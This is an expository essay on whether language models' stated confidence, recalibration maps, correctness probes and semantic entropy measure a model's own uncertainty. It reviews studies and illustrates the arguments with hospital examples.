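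q × (2p − p²) − (1 − q) × p² = 2pq − p²

which is highest when p equals q. With a 70% chance of being right, stating 95% earns 0.43 on average and stating 70% earns 0.49.

The reward is also higher when the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 35% of the time gets an average reward of 0.12 if it always states 35%. If it could state 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one, it would get 0.35. A rising map applied from outside can't provide this improvement.

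After training, the ECE had fallen from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Stating 35.8% confidence for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained confidence does help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, with a resolution of at least 0.064. Some of that resolution could come from recognising the type of question. In another test in the same study, accuracy without access to documents ranged from 5.6% on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, to 54.8% on TriviaQA. Stating the average accuracy for each of the five sets in that test would give a resolution of 0.027. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the model learned more than which set a question came from.

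Guo and colleagues also looked at what training had changed inside the model. They used the logit lens, which shows what output the activations at each layer would lead to if the model stopped there. Before training, right and wrong answers both led to high confidence digits. Afterwards, the late layers shifted doubtful answers towards low digits. Training changed the model's word-by-word probabilities at the confidence digits but hardly at all in the reasoning before them. The activations before and after training were also similar in every layer, scoring close to 1 on a measure that equals 1 when their geometry is identical. The researchers conclude that the pre-trained model already had a weak confidence signal, and that training made the model express it more faithfully. Their results fit this account, though a small but important change could also leave the similarity measure near 1.

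They also trained a model to write a marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it. The marker therefore raised the expected score only when the chance of being right was below 57%. The share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. This time, the activations in the late layers moved steadily away from those of the original model, so the training seems to have created a new internal state.

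The comparison with outside maps favours training, but it is not entirely fair. On five sets of factual questions, one fitted temperature lowered the ECE from 0.357 to 0.185, and the trained model reached 0.036. Of the wrong answers, 88.5% had a confidence above one half before any correction, 69.4% after temperature scaling and 3.2% after training. However, the model got only about a quarter of these questions right, and with accuracy that low, Platt scaling would probably have done better than a temperature, but the comparison left it out. Training also raised exact-match accuracy from 24.5% to 27.4%, which no such map can do. Supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to reproduce target confidences, lowered accuracy to between 21% and 22.4%.

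Training can also target a single source of doubt. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) took ambiguous sentences and clearer rewrites of them, and computed the average difference between the model activations for the two sets, which gives a direction for ambiguity. Adding this difference to a model's activations improved its calibration only sometimes. In one example, it made a model call a question about the "current Dalai Lama" ambiguous, although "current" settles who is meant. The researchers then fine-tuned models with a penalty on changes outside these ambiguity directions. They report that this improved calibration more than ordinary fine-tuning or the same method with randomly chosen directions, with little effect on accuracy. The second comparison suggests that the content of the directions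 helped. But ambiguity is a property of the question, and any reader should be unsure what "Where is the bank?" means. A model that has learned to respond to ambiguity has not necessarily learned anything about its own reliability.

### Is trained calibration only better imitation?

Someone who shares Lin, Hilton and Evans's worry about imitation could object that training a model to be calibrated just makes it a more skilful imitator. One reply is that people also learn calibration from feedback. If Maya's supervisor had told her the result of every biopsy since medical school, she might now feel 70% sure about such shadows without consulting a log, and we wouldn't say she was just imitating a radiologist who feels 70% sure.

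The reply works against one form of the objection. An apprentice who copies a weather forecaster's numbers gets numbers that fit the forecaster's knowledge. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the reward depends on whether the model's own answers are right, so numbers copied from a better-informed model would be too high and would lose points. But feedback can't rule out that the model learns how often it fails on each type of question and states that rate, like a new doctor who has memorised how often her hospital misreads each kind of scan. Her numbers would be calibrated and would be about her hospital, but they wouldn't reflect anything she saw on a particular scan. The evidence that training made an existing signal more visible counts against the model doing this, though not decisively, since that signal could itself be a measure of how hard the question looks.

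Suppose engineers managed to get the same 70% on the doctor's screen in each of these ways. The four criteria would still separate them.

| Who corrects the 95% | Information | Scale | Use | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, from her own log | yes | yes, once she adopts the log's figure | yes | yes |
| A map fitted to checked answers | yes, if the raw score sorts answers | no | no | no |
| A map fitted to a pre-trained model | yes, if the raw score sorts answers | no, the other model sets it | no | no |
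| The model, from a record in its prompt | yes, if it registers its own doubt | for that conversation, if it adopts the figure | depends on whether its conduct changes | depends on whether its doubt selects the figure |
| The model, after training | yes | yes | not shown | probably |

An outside map differs most from the rest in the "use" column. It changes a number the model has already produced, so if the doctor goes on to ask about the dose or about monitoring the patient's kidneys, the model answers as it would have without any correction. Training or a record in the prompt could affect those answers too, though Guo and colleagues didn't show that training does. In their experiments, a separate controller read the stated confidence and decided whether to search for documents. This helped a good deal, with 41.6% of the final answers right and a search on 48% of the questions, but the controller,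 rather than the model, acted on the doubt. Showing that a model acts on its own doubt requires causal tests.

Maya feels 95% sure but has a considered opinion of 70%, which she can revise when the log changes. Training also removes the model's original 95%, so the model no longer has it to correct. If the hospital starts admitting children and the model's accuracy drops, its stated confidence may stay where training put it until someone retrains it, fits another map or tells it about the new results.

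## Is a probe's confidence read from the model or computed by the probe?

A recalibration map corrects a number that the model has already produced. A probe instead uses the model's activations to predict whether the model's answer is right. If the hospital used a probe, the doctor's screen could show "B, 70%" even if the model had written nothing about its confidence. Because the probe uses the model's activations, its number can seem to be what the model really thinks.

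### Building a correctness probe

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) built probes for Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B further trained to predict events in the news. Most correctness probes are built in a similar way.

Sarfati and colleagues first ran the model on about 52,000 questions, usually with a few news articles attached. One question was where a rapper charged with a terror offence would have their first court hearing. The model reasoned about each question, gave an answer and stated a probability.

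Each of a model's layers (this one has 36) produces a long list of activations for every token of text. The simplest probe uses the list from one layer at one token, often the last token of the question, before the model begins to answer. Sarfati and colleagues combined the lists over a longer stretch of text, for example by averaging them.

Then someone has to mark the answers right or wrong. Here a second language model compared each forecast with what had actually happened.

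The next step is to fit the probe. A linear probe computes

confidence = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the activations, and the weights w and the shift b are fitted by minimising cross-entropy on the marked answers. Platt scaling is the same formula with a single x, the log-odds of the model's stated confidence. At the best fit, the probe's average confidence on the training answers equals the share of them that were right. If an engineer accidentally swapped the "right" and "wrong" marks, the fit would reverse the sign of every weight and of the shift, and each 70% would become 30%, although nothing in the model had changed.

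Finally, the researchers try many layers and positions, keep the combination that does best on graded answers not used for fitting, and test it on new questions.

| Step | Comes from the model | Comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | answers | questions |
| Store activations | their values | choice of layers, tokens and way of combining them |
| Mark the answers | nothing new | right or wrong |
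| Fit the probe | differences between activations | weights and shift, from the marks |
| Choose a layer | how well each layer separates the answers | marks that decide which layer wins |
| Use on a new question | new activations | the fitted probe |

The marks therefore do two jobs. They pick out which differences between activations matter, and they set the level of the confidence. (Researchers can also train a probe to predict semantic entropy, in which case the target comes from the model's own answers.)

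### Doubt and the signs of error

Suppose two colleagues try to predict when Ruth, the pharmacist, will get a dose wrong. One watches for the frown that appears when she is uneasy and about to recalculate. The other has counted her mistakes, found that she makes more of them with children's doses, and checks whether each prescription is for a child. Both could make calibrated predictions. Ruth also knows when a prescription is for a child, but she may not know that she gets children's doses wrong more often.

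A correctness probe may read an internal state, like Ruth's unease, that represents the model's chance of being right. Or the model may represent only the topic, difficulty and familiarity of the question, and the probe may have learned from the marks which of these go with mistakes.

A probe can score fairly well by detecting only a question's topic. Suppose half the hospital's questions are about diagnosis, of which the model gets 80% right, and half are about doses, of which it gets 50% right. A probe that outputs 80% for every diagnosis question and 50% for every dose question is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.66.

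Familiarity is a harder case because it partly concerns the model, whose activations may encode that a drug's name was rare in its training data. But they can encode this without encoding that the model's answer about the drug is probably wrong.

### What random labels can rule out

A probe can score well by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech. For comparison, they gave every word a random tag, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective, and trained the same kind of probe on those tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

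"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" argues that a probe's accuracy depends on what the probe itself can learn as well as on the representations it is given. In its part-of-speech tests, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that were about as accurate. This is a reason to prefer simple probes, since a more complex one can compute more of the answer itself. But even a linear probe can turn "this is a dose question" into a lower confidence, because doing so takes only a weighted sum.

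Others have questioned the control itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best possible predictor of the random tags is a pure memoriser, which makes the task a strange stand-in for language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74% on random tags, only 20 points below its score on real ones, although other tests suggested that the method did little of the computation itself. The activations identify the word, so they help with any task that depends on the word, even a random one.

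The usual control for correctness probes shuffles the "right" and "wrong" marks among all the answers. If a probe trained on the shuffled marks scores near 0.5 on new questions, the original probe's score didn't come from a flaw in the procedure. But shuffling also removes any link between topic and mistakes, such as the one between dose questions and mistakes, so a probe that detects only the topic would also fall to 0.5.

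*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more demanding control. Its probes predict success from activations at different positions in a model's reasoning, and success rates vary by position. The control shuffles the marks only within each position, which preserves those rates. An engineer at the hospital could likewise shuffle the marks within each topic. Half the dose answers would still be marked right, but that half would be chosen at random. A probe that had learned only topics would do equally well on the shuffled and real marks, so any advantage on the real marks would have to come from something else.

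### Predicting errors from the question alone

A more direct check is to predict the model's mistakes without using its activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with the best of four predictors that used only the question's words, length, subject and expected difficulty. On 784 factual questions, a probe for Qwen3-1.7B was at most about three percentage points more accurate than the best of them, and on obscure questions it was 2.5 points less accurate. The probe's score is the highest of 29, one per layer, so a small lead could be due to chance.

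The result was very different for Llama 3.2 3B, whose probes beat the question-only predictors by 21 to 25 points on two other sets of factual questions. Size didn't explain the gap, because Qwen3-4B is larger and its probes led by only about six points on one of those sets. Kazei notes that Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions that it tended to answer confidently but wrongly, while the reports on the other models describe no such stage. That training may have given the model a more general signal of when it doesn't know something. If so, whether a probe finds the model's own doubt may depend on the model's training as well as on how researchers build the probe.

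Mistakes can also be detected from the text of the model's answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models to write the conclusions of logical arguments. For a model with 4 billion parameters, ten simple features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted whether it was right with an AUROC of 0.947, against 0.818 for a probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which were easy to see in the text. Marking answers right when they contained certain keywords made the probes' results harder to interpret, because probes could then succeed by detecting the surface features that the marking rule rewarded.

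How much a probe seems to add depends on the baseline. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe for errors caused by misleading physics shortcuts had an AUROC 0.11 higher than a predictor based on word counts. Its lead over a predictor fitted to the model's entropy was only 0.033, which could easily be chance with 135 groups of problems. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, early in a model's reasoning, activations added little to a baseline that included question difficulty. But activations still helped to distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, which topic and difficulty can't explain because they are the same for both answers.

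Even if the probe far outperformed a word-count baseline, that wouldn't show that the model represents its own reliability, because activations capture a question's topic far better than word counts do. A stricter baseline would be a probe trained on a different model's activations to predict the first model's mistakes. If that probe did as well, the original would probably be measuring how hard the question is for any language model. This is a real possibility, because small models from other companies supplied a good temperature for GPT-4o.

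### New subjects and unlabelled probes

A probe that detects a general state of doubt should work on new kinds of questions, while one that has only learned that the model often gets dose questions wrong should be of little use on questions about law. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by training classifiers to predict whether a model knew the answer to a question. The larger classifiers were very well calibrated on new trivia questions from the same set. On other sets their calibration was often poor, with confidence mostly too low. Training on more varied questions improved calibration but made the classifiers overconfident.

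Poor calibration on a new subject is weak evidence against a real signal of doubt. The probe's average confidence is fitted to the correctness labels in its training data, so it will probably be wrong on subjects where the model's accuracy differs. A fall in AUROC is stronger evidence, because it means the direction that separated correct from incorrect answers in one subject separates them less well in another.

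Results are mixed on whether probes transfer to new kinds of question. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on general trivia, using activations from just before the model began to answer. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions better than the models' stated confidence did. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found reasonable transfer within a field but not consistently between fields, such as from facts to mathematics. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), one of the more robust probes kept between 46% and 81% of its original score in unfamiliar settings, and the results depended on how the researchers had marked the answers. These findings fit a signal of how familiar a fact is better than a general signal of correctness.

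Probes for whether a statement is true have the same weakness. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann tried to repair probes that had failed on negated sentences. They expanded the training data with the non-negated versions of the test sentences and 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on negated scientific facts was still only 53% to 60%. They suspect that such probes detect a property such as being widely believed or easy to check online.

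One could try to leave out the marks altogether. Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that gives a probe pairs of statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". It trains the probe to give the two statements probabilities p and q that add up to one, without letting it answer 50% to everything, by minimising the average over all pairs of

(1 − p − q)² + (the smaller of p and q)²

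When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this on a 33-billion-parameter model, the probes' accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is chance. The probes had mostly learned to detect the word "not". At one layer, they assigned an average probability of being true of 97% to affirmative sentences and 4% to negated ones, although about half of each were true.

Even a successful probe of this kind wouldn't measure the model's degree of confidence. The loss is 0.16 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 but 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01, so training pushes every pair towards certainty. Training without correctness labels removes one outside source of the confidence scale, but the loss formula then sets the scale.

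### Changing the activations

These checks don't show whether the model uses what the probe finds. To test that, researchers add a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the activations while the model runs and see what changes. If the vector represents the model's doubt, pushing the activations towards "wrong" should make the model hedge or decline to answer more often.

Kazei did this with two directions in Qwen3-1.7B, one separating refusals from wrong answers and the other separating right answers from wrong ones. Pushing the activations towards refusal, by slightly less than their own size, made 97% of the formerly wrong answers open with refusal wording such as "As of", though only 30% ended as real refusals. Pushing along the other direction had no comparable effect. It changed a few borderline answers whichever way the push went, which suggests that the size of the push mattered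 rather than its direction. Kazei's explanation is that the model itself does the refusing, so its activations must carry that decision, whereas being right depends on the world, and nothing requires the model to represent it.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports a similar contrast in Gemma 4. A probe that predicted whether the model would decline to answer had an AUROC of 0.94, while one that predicted whether its answer was right had about 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), steering did change how often Gemma 3 declined, but the steering direction was built from the model's own output confidence rather than from answers marked right or wrong.

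Other experiments on correctness and truth gave similar results, with some exceptions. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that probes could predict correctness and stated confidence from many places in a model, including places where changing the activations had no effect. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovered the truth perfectly from a model that never told it to a rival, but small pushes along the probe's direction produced no orderly change in the model's answers. Since the model's rate of truthful answers was already zero, the experiment could only have detected an increase. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) did find an effect in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage instead of writing one token after another. A push towards "correct" slightly lowered the probability the model gave to its chosen answer, while random pushes of the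 same size didn't. But the push didn't make the right answer more likely, and if the direction represented the model's confidence in its chosen answer, the push would be expected to raise that confidence.

If steering along a probe's direction doesn't change the model's behavior, that doesn't prove the model ignores its own reliability, since the probe may have found a poor approximation of the direction the model uses. Kazei fitted another refusal probe to a slightly different form of the activations. It separated the answers equally well but had half the effect when used for steering. So we can't infer how much a model relies on a direction from how well that direction predicts something.

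### The forecaster and its probe

Sarfati and colleagues tested their probe on 3,020 forecasts, ten from the forecasting model for each of 302 new questions. The probe they chose read layer 21 late in the model's reasoning and used products of pairs of activation summaries instead of a plain average.

| | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, new questions of the same kind | 0.093 | 0.044 |
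| ECE, sports news | 0.089 | 0.064 |
| ECE, Al Jazeera news | 0.178 | 0.140 |
| AUROC, new questions of the same kind | 0.758 | 0.756 |

The model's stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 50% and too high above it. Forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% came true 44% of the time. The probe's numbers were close to the observed frequencies throughout the range.

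The last row of the table shows that the probe was no better than the model's stated confidence at telling right forecasts from wrong ones, so its whole advantage was in the overall level of its confidence. But the researchers had fitted the probe to answers marked right or wrong and left the stated confidence uncorrected. An isotonic curve fitted to the stated confidence would turn 0.93 into about 0.70 and 0.75 into about 0.44, and would probably have removed most of the probe's advantage without any access to the activations. Sarfati and colleagues made this comparison in a separate experiment on competition mathematics, with a model trained to state calibrated confidence. The corrected stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143.

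In mathematics, however, the probe had an advantage that recalibration can't supply. Its AUROC was 0.929, against 0.865 for the model's token probabilities, and for the original Qwen3-8B it was 0.894 against 0.752. On the news forecasts, two models from another developer, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, gave intermediate results, with AUROCs about 0.1 higher for their probes than for their stated confidence. After the researchers excluded runs whose reasoning had already revealed an answer or a probability, the difference remained clear for GLM-4.5-Air but could have been chance for GLM-4.7-Flash.

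It is unclear whether the 8-billion-parameter forecaster's probe detects the model's doubt or the difficulty of the question. Probes that used activations only up to the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. Those activations are the same in all ten runs of a question, so the probe can only be telling easy questions from hard ones. Some questions were easier because the articles mentioned the correct answer. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when they did, and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. If a tenth of the prompts contained the answer, and the model got 90% of those and 30% of the rest right, a probe that only recognised such prompts would have an AUROC of 0.62. Sarfati and colleagues didn't compare the probe with a predictor that saw only the question and articles.

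Probes trained on random marks scored near chance for the GLM models and in mathematics, but the researchers ran no such control for the forecaster itself. They also seem to have chosen the forecaster's probe from 756 combinations of layer, position and method by their scores on the test questions, which probably makes its figures slightly too good. On Al Jazeera news questions, the probe's ECE was three times as high as on the original kind of question, though still lower than the stated confidence's.

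The best evidence that the probe follows something in the forecasting itself comes from changes to the prompt. The researchers removed one article or inserted a misleading one 1,792 times, and in 84% of cases the probe's number and the stated probability moved in the same direction. In 107 cases, removing an article changed the forecast by more than five points, but the written reasoning differed no more than it would by chance. The probe's number still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 79% of these cases. So the probe responds to evidence much as the forecast does, but a changed prompt could affect the two by separate routes. The researchers didn't alter the activations to see whether the forecast depends on them.

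Sarfati and colleagues' experiment shows that a component trained on outcomes can compute a calibrated number from the model's activations, and that this model's stated confidence sorted its forecasts just as well. These results don't establish their conclusion that the model's overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report".

### Why decodable is weaker than used

Villuri and colleagues found an extreme case of information that a model contains but doesn't use. They showed a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them invalid, and asked whether each one followed. It answered "yes" every time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Even the gap between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" separated them with an AUROC of 0.887, but the "yes" logit was always higher, so the answer never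 changed. Subtracting one fitted number from the gap raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

Larger models can show something similar on multiple-choice questions. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained one probe to find the correct option and another to find the option the model would choose. The probe for the correct option was right more often than the model, so the model would have made fewer mistakes if it had fully used the information this probe used.

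Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to a man who predicts share prices by reversing the forecasts of his uncle, who is always wrong. The nephew's predictions are excellent and depend entirely on his uncle, but they aren't his uncle's opinions, and his uncle goes on buying the wrong shares. They also adopt the philosopher Harding's three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent something: the pattern must carry information about the thing, the system must use the pattern, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the thing.

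The last condition is useful for correctness probes because it distinguishes the model's mistakes from the probe's. Suppose a probe shows 90% for a wrong answer about a kidney drug. If the model has a state that means "I am probably right", that state was mistaken. If the activations record only that the question is about a common drug, which is true, the mistake belongs to the probe, which had learned that the model usually answers questions about common drugs correctly.

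So a probe's confidence can meet the criterion of information, to the extent that it predicts mistakes better than the question and the answer's surface do. The evidence is good for Llama 3.2 3B and in the mathematical tests, and weak for the smaller Qwen model. The probe doesn't meet the criterion of scale, because the marked answers set the level of its confidence, as they do in Platt scaling. Its accuracy can't show whether the model uses the information, and most experiments that push activations along correctness directions have found little sign that it does. The probe doesn't meet the criterion of report either, because the model may still write "95%" when the doctor asks how sure it is about drug B, whatever number the probe shows on the screen.

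## Does variation among a model's answers measure its confidence?

A recalibration map and a correctness probe both need answers that someone has marked right or wrong, and those marks set the level of the number on the doctor's screen. Engineers can also get a number without marked answers by asking the model the same question several times and measuring how much its answers differ. If it names drug B every time, it seems sure, and if it names five different drugs, it seems to be guessing. This method uses no outside information about the model's accuracy, so its number looks like a better candidate for the model's own uncertainty.

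### How semantic entropy works

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 for questions that a model answers in its own words. Suppose the doctor asks for the likeliest cause of a patient's chest pain, and the engineers run the model ten times with some randomness in its output. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, then compares the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other. If p is a group's share of the answers, then

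semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Suppose six of ten answers name a heart attack, three name an inflammation around the heart and one names a panic attack. The entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed.

The grouping is a matter of judgement, though. Suppose that four of the six answers were "a heart attack" and two were "a heart attack in the lower wall of the heart". The longer answer entails the shorter one, but not the reverse. A lenient judge keeps the six together. A judge that requires entailment in both directions splits them into four and two, which raises the entropy to 1.28 even though the model's answers haven't changed.

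The entropy estimate also depends on the number of answers sampled. With three, it can only be 0, 0.64 or 1.10. With ten, there is about a one-in-three chance that an answer the model gives 10% of the time won't appear.

An entropy of 0.90 describes the whole set of answers, so it is the same whether the screen shows "heart attack" or "panic attack", and it isn't the chance that either is right. To show a percentage, engineers can use the share of answers that agree with the displayed one, here 60% for "heart attack" and 10% for "panic attack". They can also fit a map from entropy to accuracy, but that again requires marked answers.

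### Temperature and sampling method

Keeling and Street doubt that the usual measurements track a model's credences, and they have a specific objection to using the variation among its answers. If a model has credences, they presumably depend on its weights, the numbers that training fixed. But the variation among its answers also depends on settings that the user chooses.

One setting is the temperature, which divides the logits of each token as the model writes. Temperature scaling uses the same operation, but here it changes which words the model produces. Another setting is the sampling method, such as top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold p, or top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most likely tokens. With p close to 0, almost any model will give the same answer every time.

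Suppose a model answers with a single letter, and at a temperature of 1 it gives B 60%, C 30% and D 10%.

| Setting | B | C | D | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no restriction | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 |
| T = 0.5, no restriction | 78% | 20% | 2% | 0.59 |
| T = 2, no restriction | 47% | 33% | 19% | 1.04 |
| T = 1, top-p with p = 0.8 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0.64 |
| T = 1, top-p with p = 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

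An engineer could thus report that the same model is 47% or 100% sure of B without changing the model or the question.

Keeling and Street answer that combining a temperature of 1 with top-p sampling at p = 1 is less arbitrary than other settings. Developers usually train models at a temperature of 1, so the probabilities at that temperature are the ones that training adjusted. Setting p to 1 excludes no tokens, so the model samples each token with exactly the probability it assigns to that token.

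This removes the arbitrariness, but the probabilities at a temperature of 1 still reflect whatever training rewarded. A base model learns to match how often each continuation occurs in text. If 60% of the texts that answer a question repeat a myth, a well-trained base model will tend to repeat it about 60% of the time. That figure measures how common the claim is, which may be a poor guide to how likely it is to be true.

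Later training that rewards right answers instead favours a model that always gives the answer most likely to be right. Suppose the 60%, 30% and 10% are accurate chances of being right. A model that draws its answers in those proportions will be right 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time, but one that always answers B will be right 60% of the time. The second model's answers would have an entropy of 0 even at Keeling and Street's neutral settings, but it would still be wrong on 40% of such questions.

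### Is a tendency to vary a credence?

Keeling and Street know of no mechanism that would make the spread of a model's answers reliably reflect its credences, even with neutral settings. They allow that someone may find one and advise caution until then.

They note a similarity with people. Someone who is 95% sure of something may be disposed to report figures close to 95%, although any single report may be off. But this comparison concerns repeated reports of confidence, whereas semantic entropy uses repeated answers, and the two methods treat variation in opposite ways. If a model is asked 100 times how sure it is and gives figures between 93% and 97%, the variation is noise and the middle of the range is the estimate. If it is asked 100 times who directed *Fight Club*, the variation in its answers is supposed to measure its uncertainty. A model that reported 50% confidence all 100 times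 would be very unsure even though its reports didn't vary.

Suppose a colleague asks Ruth, the pharmacist, for the maximum dose of a rarely used drug on ten different days. She says 20 mg on six days and 40 mg on four. Her answers don't show whether she was unsure every day and picked a figure each time, or felt certain every day but remembered different figures.

Ruth could also be unsure and never vary. If she is 60% sure of 20 mg, she does best by saying "20 mg" every time, so her ten answers would look certain. A behaviourist who follows Savage would expect this, because someone who maximises her expected winnings bets on the likelier answer whenever the stakes are equal. A behaviourist therefore can't say that a 60% credence is a tendency to give an answer 60% of the time. For a mentalist, the tendency is at most an effect of a credence. On both views variation is evidence about credences,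 and using it that way requires some independent reason to think that the two are correlated.

Variation among repeated answers is easier to study in models than in people. People remember their earlier answers, but a model starts every run with the same weights and no memory of previous runs. Its answers are therefore independent draws from one fixed state, and their spread is a property of the model. However, that spread doesn't necessarily reflect doubt. If a doctor asks for the name of a drug that lowers blood pressure, ten runs might produce ten different drugs, all correct. The entropy would be 2.30 nats, though the model might have no doubt about any of them.

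Under the four criteria, variation does better on scale than the methods that use marked answers, because the model's own probabilities largely set the shares, although the engineers' settings and the judge also affect them. Whether variation meets the criterion of use is more doubtful. No run has access to the others, so the model can't look something up because its ten answers disagreed. The probabilities that produce the disagreement are present in each run and could influence what the model does, but the spread of the answers doesn't show whether they do.

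### When the model repeats its mistakes

Variation among a model's answers meets the criterion of information only if its wrong answers vary more than its right ones. If the model makes the same mistake every time, sampling it repeatedly will not reveal the error.

In Byun and colleagues' medical tests, the largest Qwen3-VL model had an average agreement of 95% but an accuracy of only 65%. Even if it had agreed with itself perfectly on every question it got right, its agreement on the other 35% must have averaged at least (0.95 − 0.65) ÷ 0.35 = 86%, so it mostly repeated its mistakes. On Müller and colleagues' mostly scientific questions, by contrast, agreement was well calibrated. How far agreement can be trusted therefore depends on the model and the subject, and an engineer needs answers marked right or wrong to find out.

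When models reason before answering, much of the variation can arise in the reasoning. Suppose that seven of ten lines of reasoning lead to drug B and three to drug C, and that the probability of the final letter is close to 100% in every run. Agreement among the runs is then only 70%. Smolin and Wilder's experiment with separate lines of reasoning suggests that such cases are realistic. To capture this variation, engineers have to sample the whole response, since resampling only the final answer after one fixed line of reasoning would miss it.

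### Predicting the spread from one run

Sampling 20 answers takes about 20 times as much compute as generating one. Engineers can avoid the extra compute by training a probe to predict semantic entropy. They sample answers to a large set of questions, compute the entropy for each question, label it high or low using a cut-off, and fit the probe to predict the label from the model's activations in a single run. When a new question arrives, the model processes it once and the probe estimates how much the model's answers would have varied.

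The labels come from the model's own answers, so nobody has to know which ones are right. Such a probe should also find something, because the activations at the end of a question determine the probabilities of the answer's first token, so they must contain at least part of what makes the answers vary. As Kazei pointed out, they need not contain information about whether an answer is right.

Outside choices still matter, because the judge, the sampling settings and the cut-off all shape the labels that the probe learns to reproduce. The probe may also simply detect topics on which the model's answers tend to vary, so it needs the same kinds of control as a correctness probe. Its output is the chance that a question is high-entropy, so an output of 70% doesn't mean that the answer has a 70% or a 30% chance of being right. Even a perfect probe of this kind would fail to flag mistakes that the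 model always repeats.

### Does a model's wording match its variation?

Some researchers use variation among a model's answers to judge what it writes about its own confidence. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, asked a range of models questions from ten datasets and compared the wording of each answer with the variation among repeated answers.

A judge, Google's model Gemini 2.0 Flash, split each response into separate claims and rated how decisively the response stated each one, from 0 to 1. One of the examples in its instructions gives 0.689 to a sentence containing "probably". The researchers then collected 20 more responses to the same question, and the judge decided whether each supported the claim. Support counted as 1, contradiction as 0 and an unclear case as one half. They call the average the model's intrinsic confidence, and score each response by

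faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

If 14 of the 20 responses support a claim, the model's intrinsic confidence in it is 0.70. Saying the claim is "probably" true scores about 0.99, while stating it flatly scores 0.70. For a whole dataset, the researchers average scores across ten levels of intrinsic confidence, weighting each equally. This prevents a model with mostly high confidence from scoring well just by always sounding sure. A model that stated everything flatly would score 0.5 if its answers covered all ten levels.

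Without instructions to express doubt, the 16 models in the first version of the study had average scores between 0.36 and 0.54. They often answered without hedging even when their repeated responses disagreed. With the best of four simple instructions for each dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. The researchers then had two other models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write longer prompts that tell a model it is good at sensing its own certainty and give it examples of hedged language. In Liu and colleagues' later version, with 19 models, these prompts raised the average score by up to 0.30 over no instruction, and human annotators preferred the responses they produced to those from a simple instruction 83% of the time. The repeated responses varied about as much as before, so the improvement came from how the models worded their answers.

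A model can do well on the score without distinguishing between its answers. Suppose a model worded every claim as "about even", a decisiveness of 0.5. The score gives equal weight to every level of intrinsic confidence from 0 to 1, so the average gap between confidence and decisiveness would be 0.25 and the model would score 0.75. On one dataset of factual questions, the new prompts produced scores of up to 0.75 for most of the models tested. These scores alone don't show whether the models hedged every claim equally. In the first version's tests with simple instructions, only two of the 16 models had a correlation above 0.25 between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence, averaged by dataset.

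### How intrinsic is the intrinsic confidence?

Whether these results concern the model's own uncertainty depends on the 20 responses. The judge seems to be a minor problem here. On 160 examples, confidence scores based on its decisions correlated at 0.98 with scores based on the researchers' own labels. Most of the examples were short factual answers, which are easier to compare than long diagnoses.

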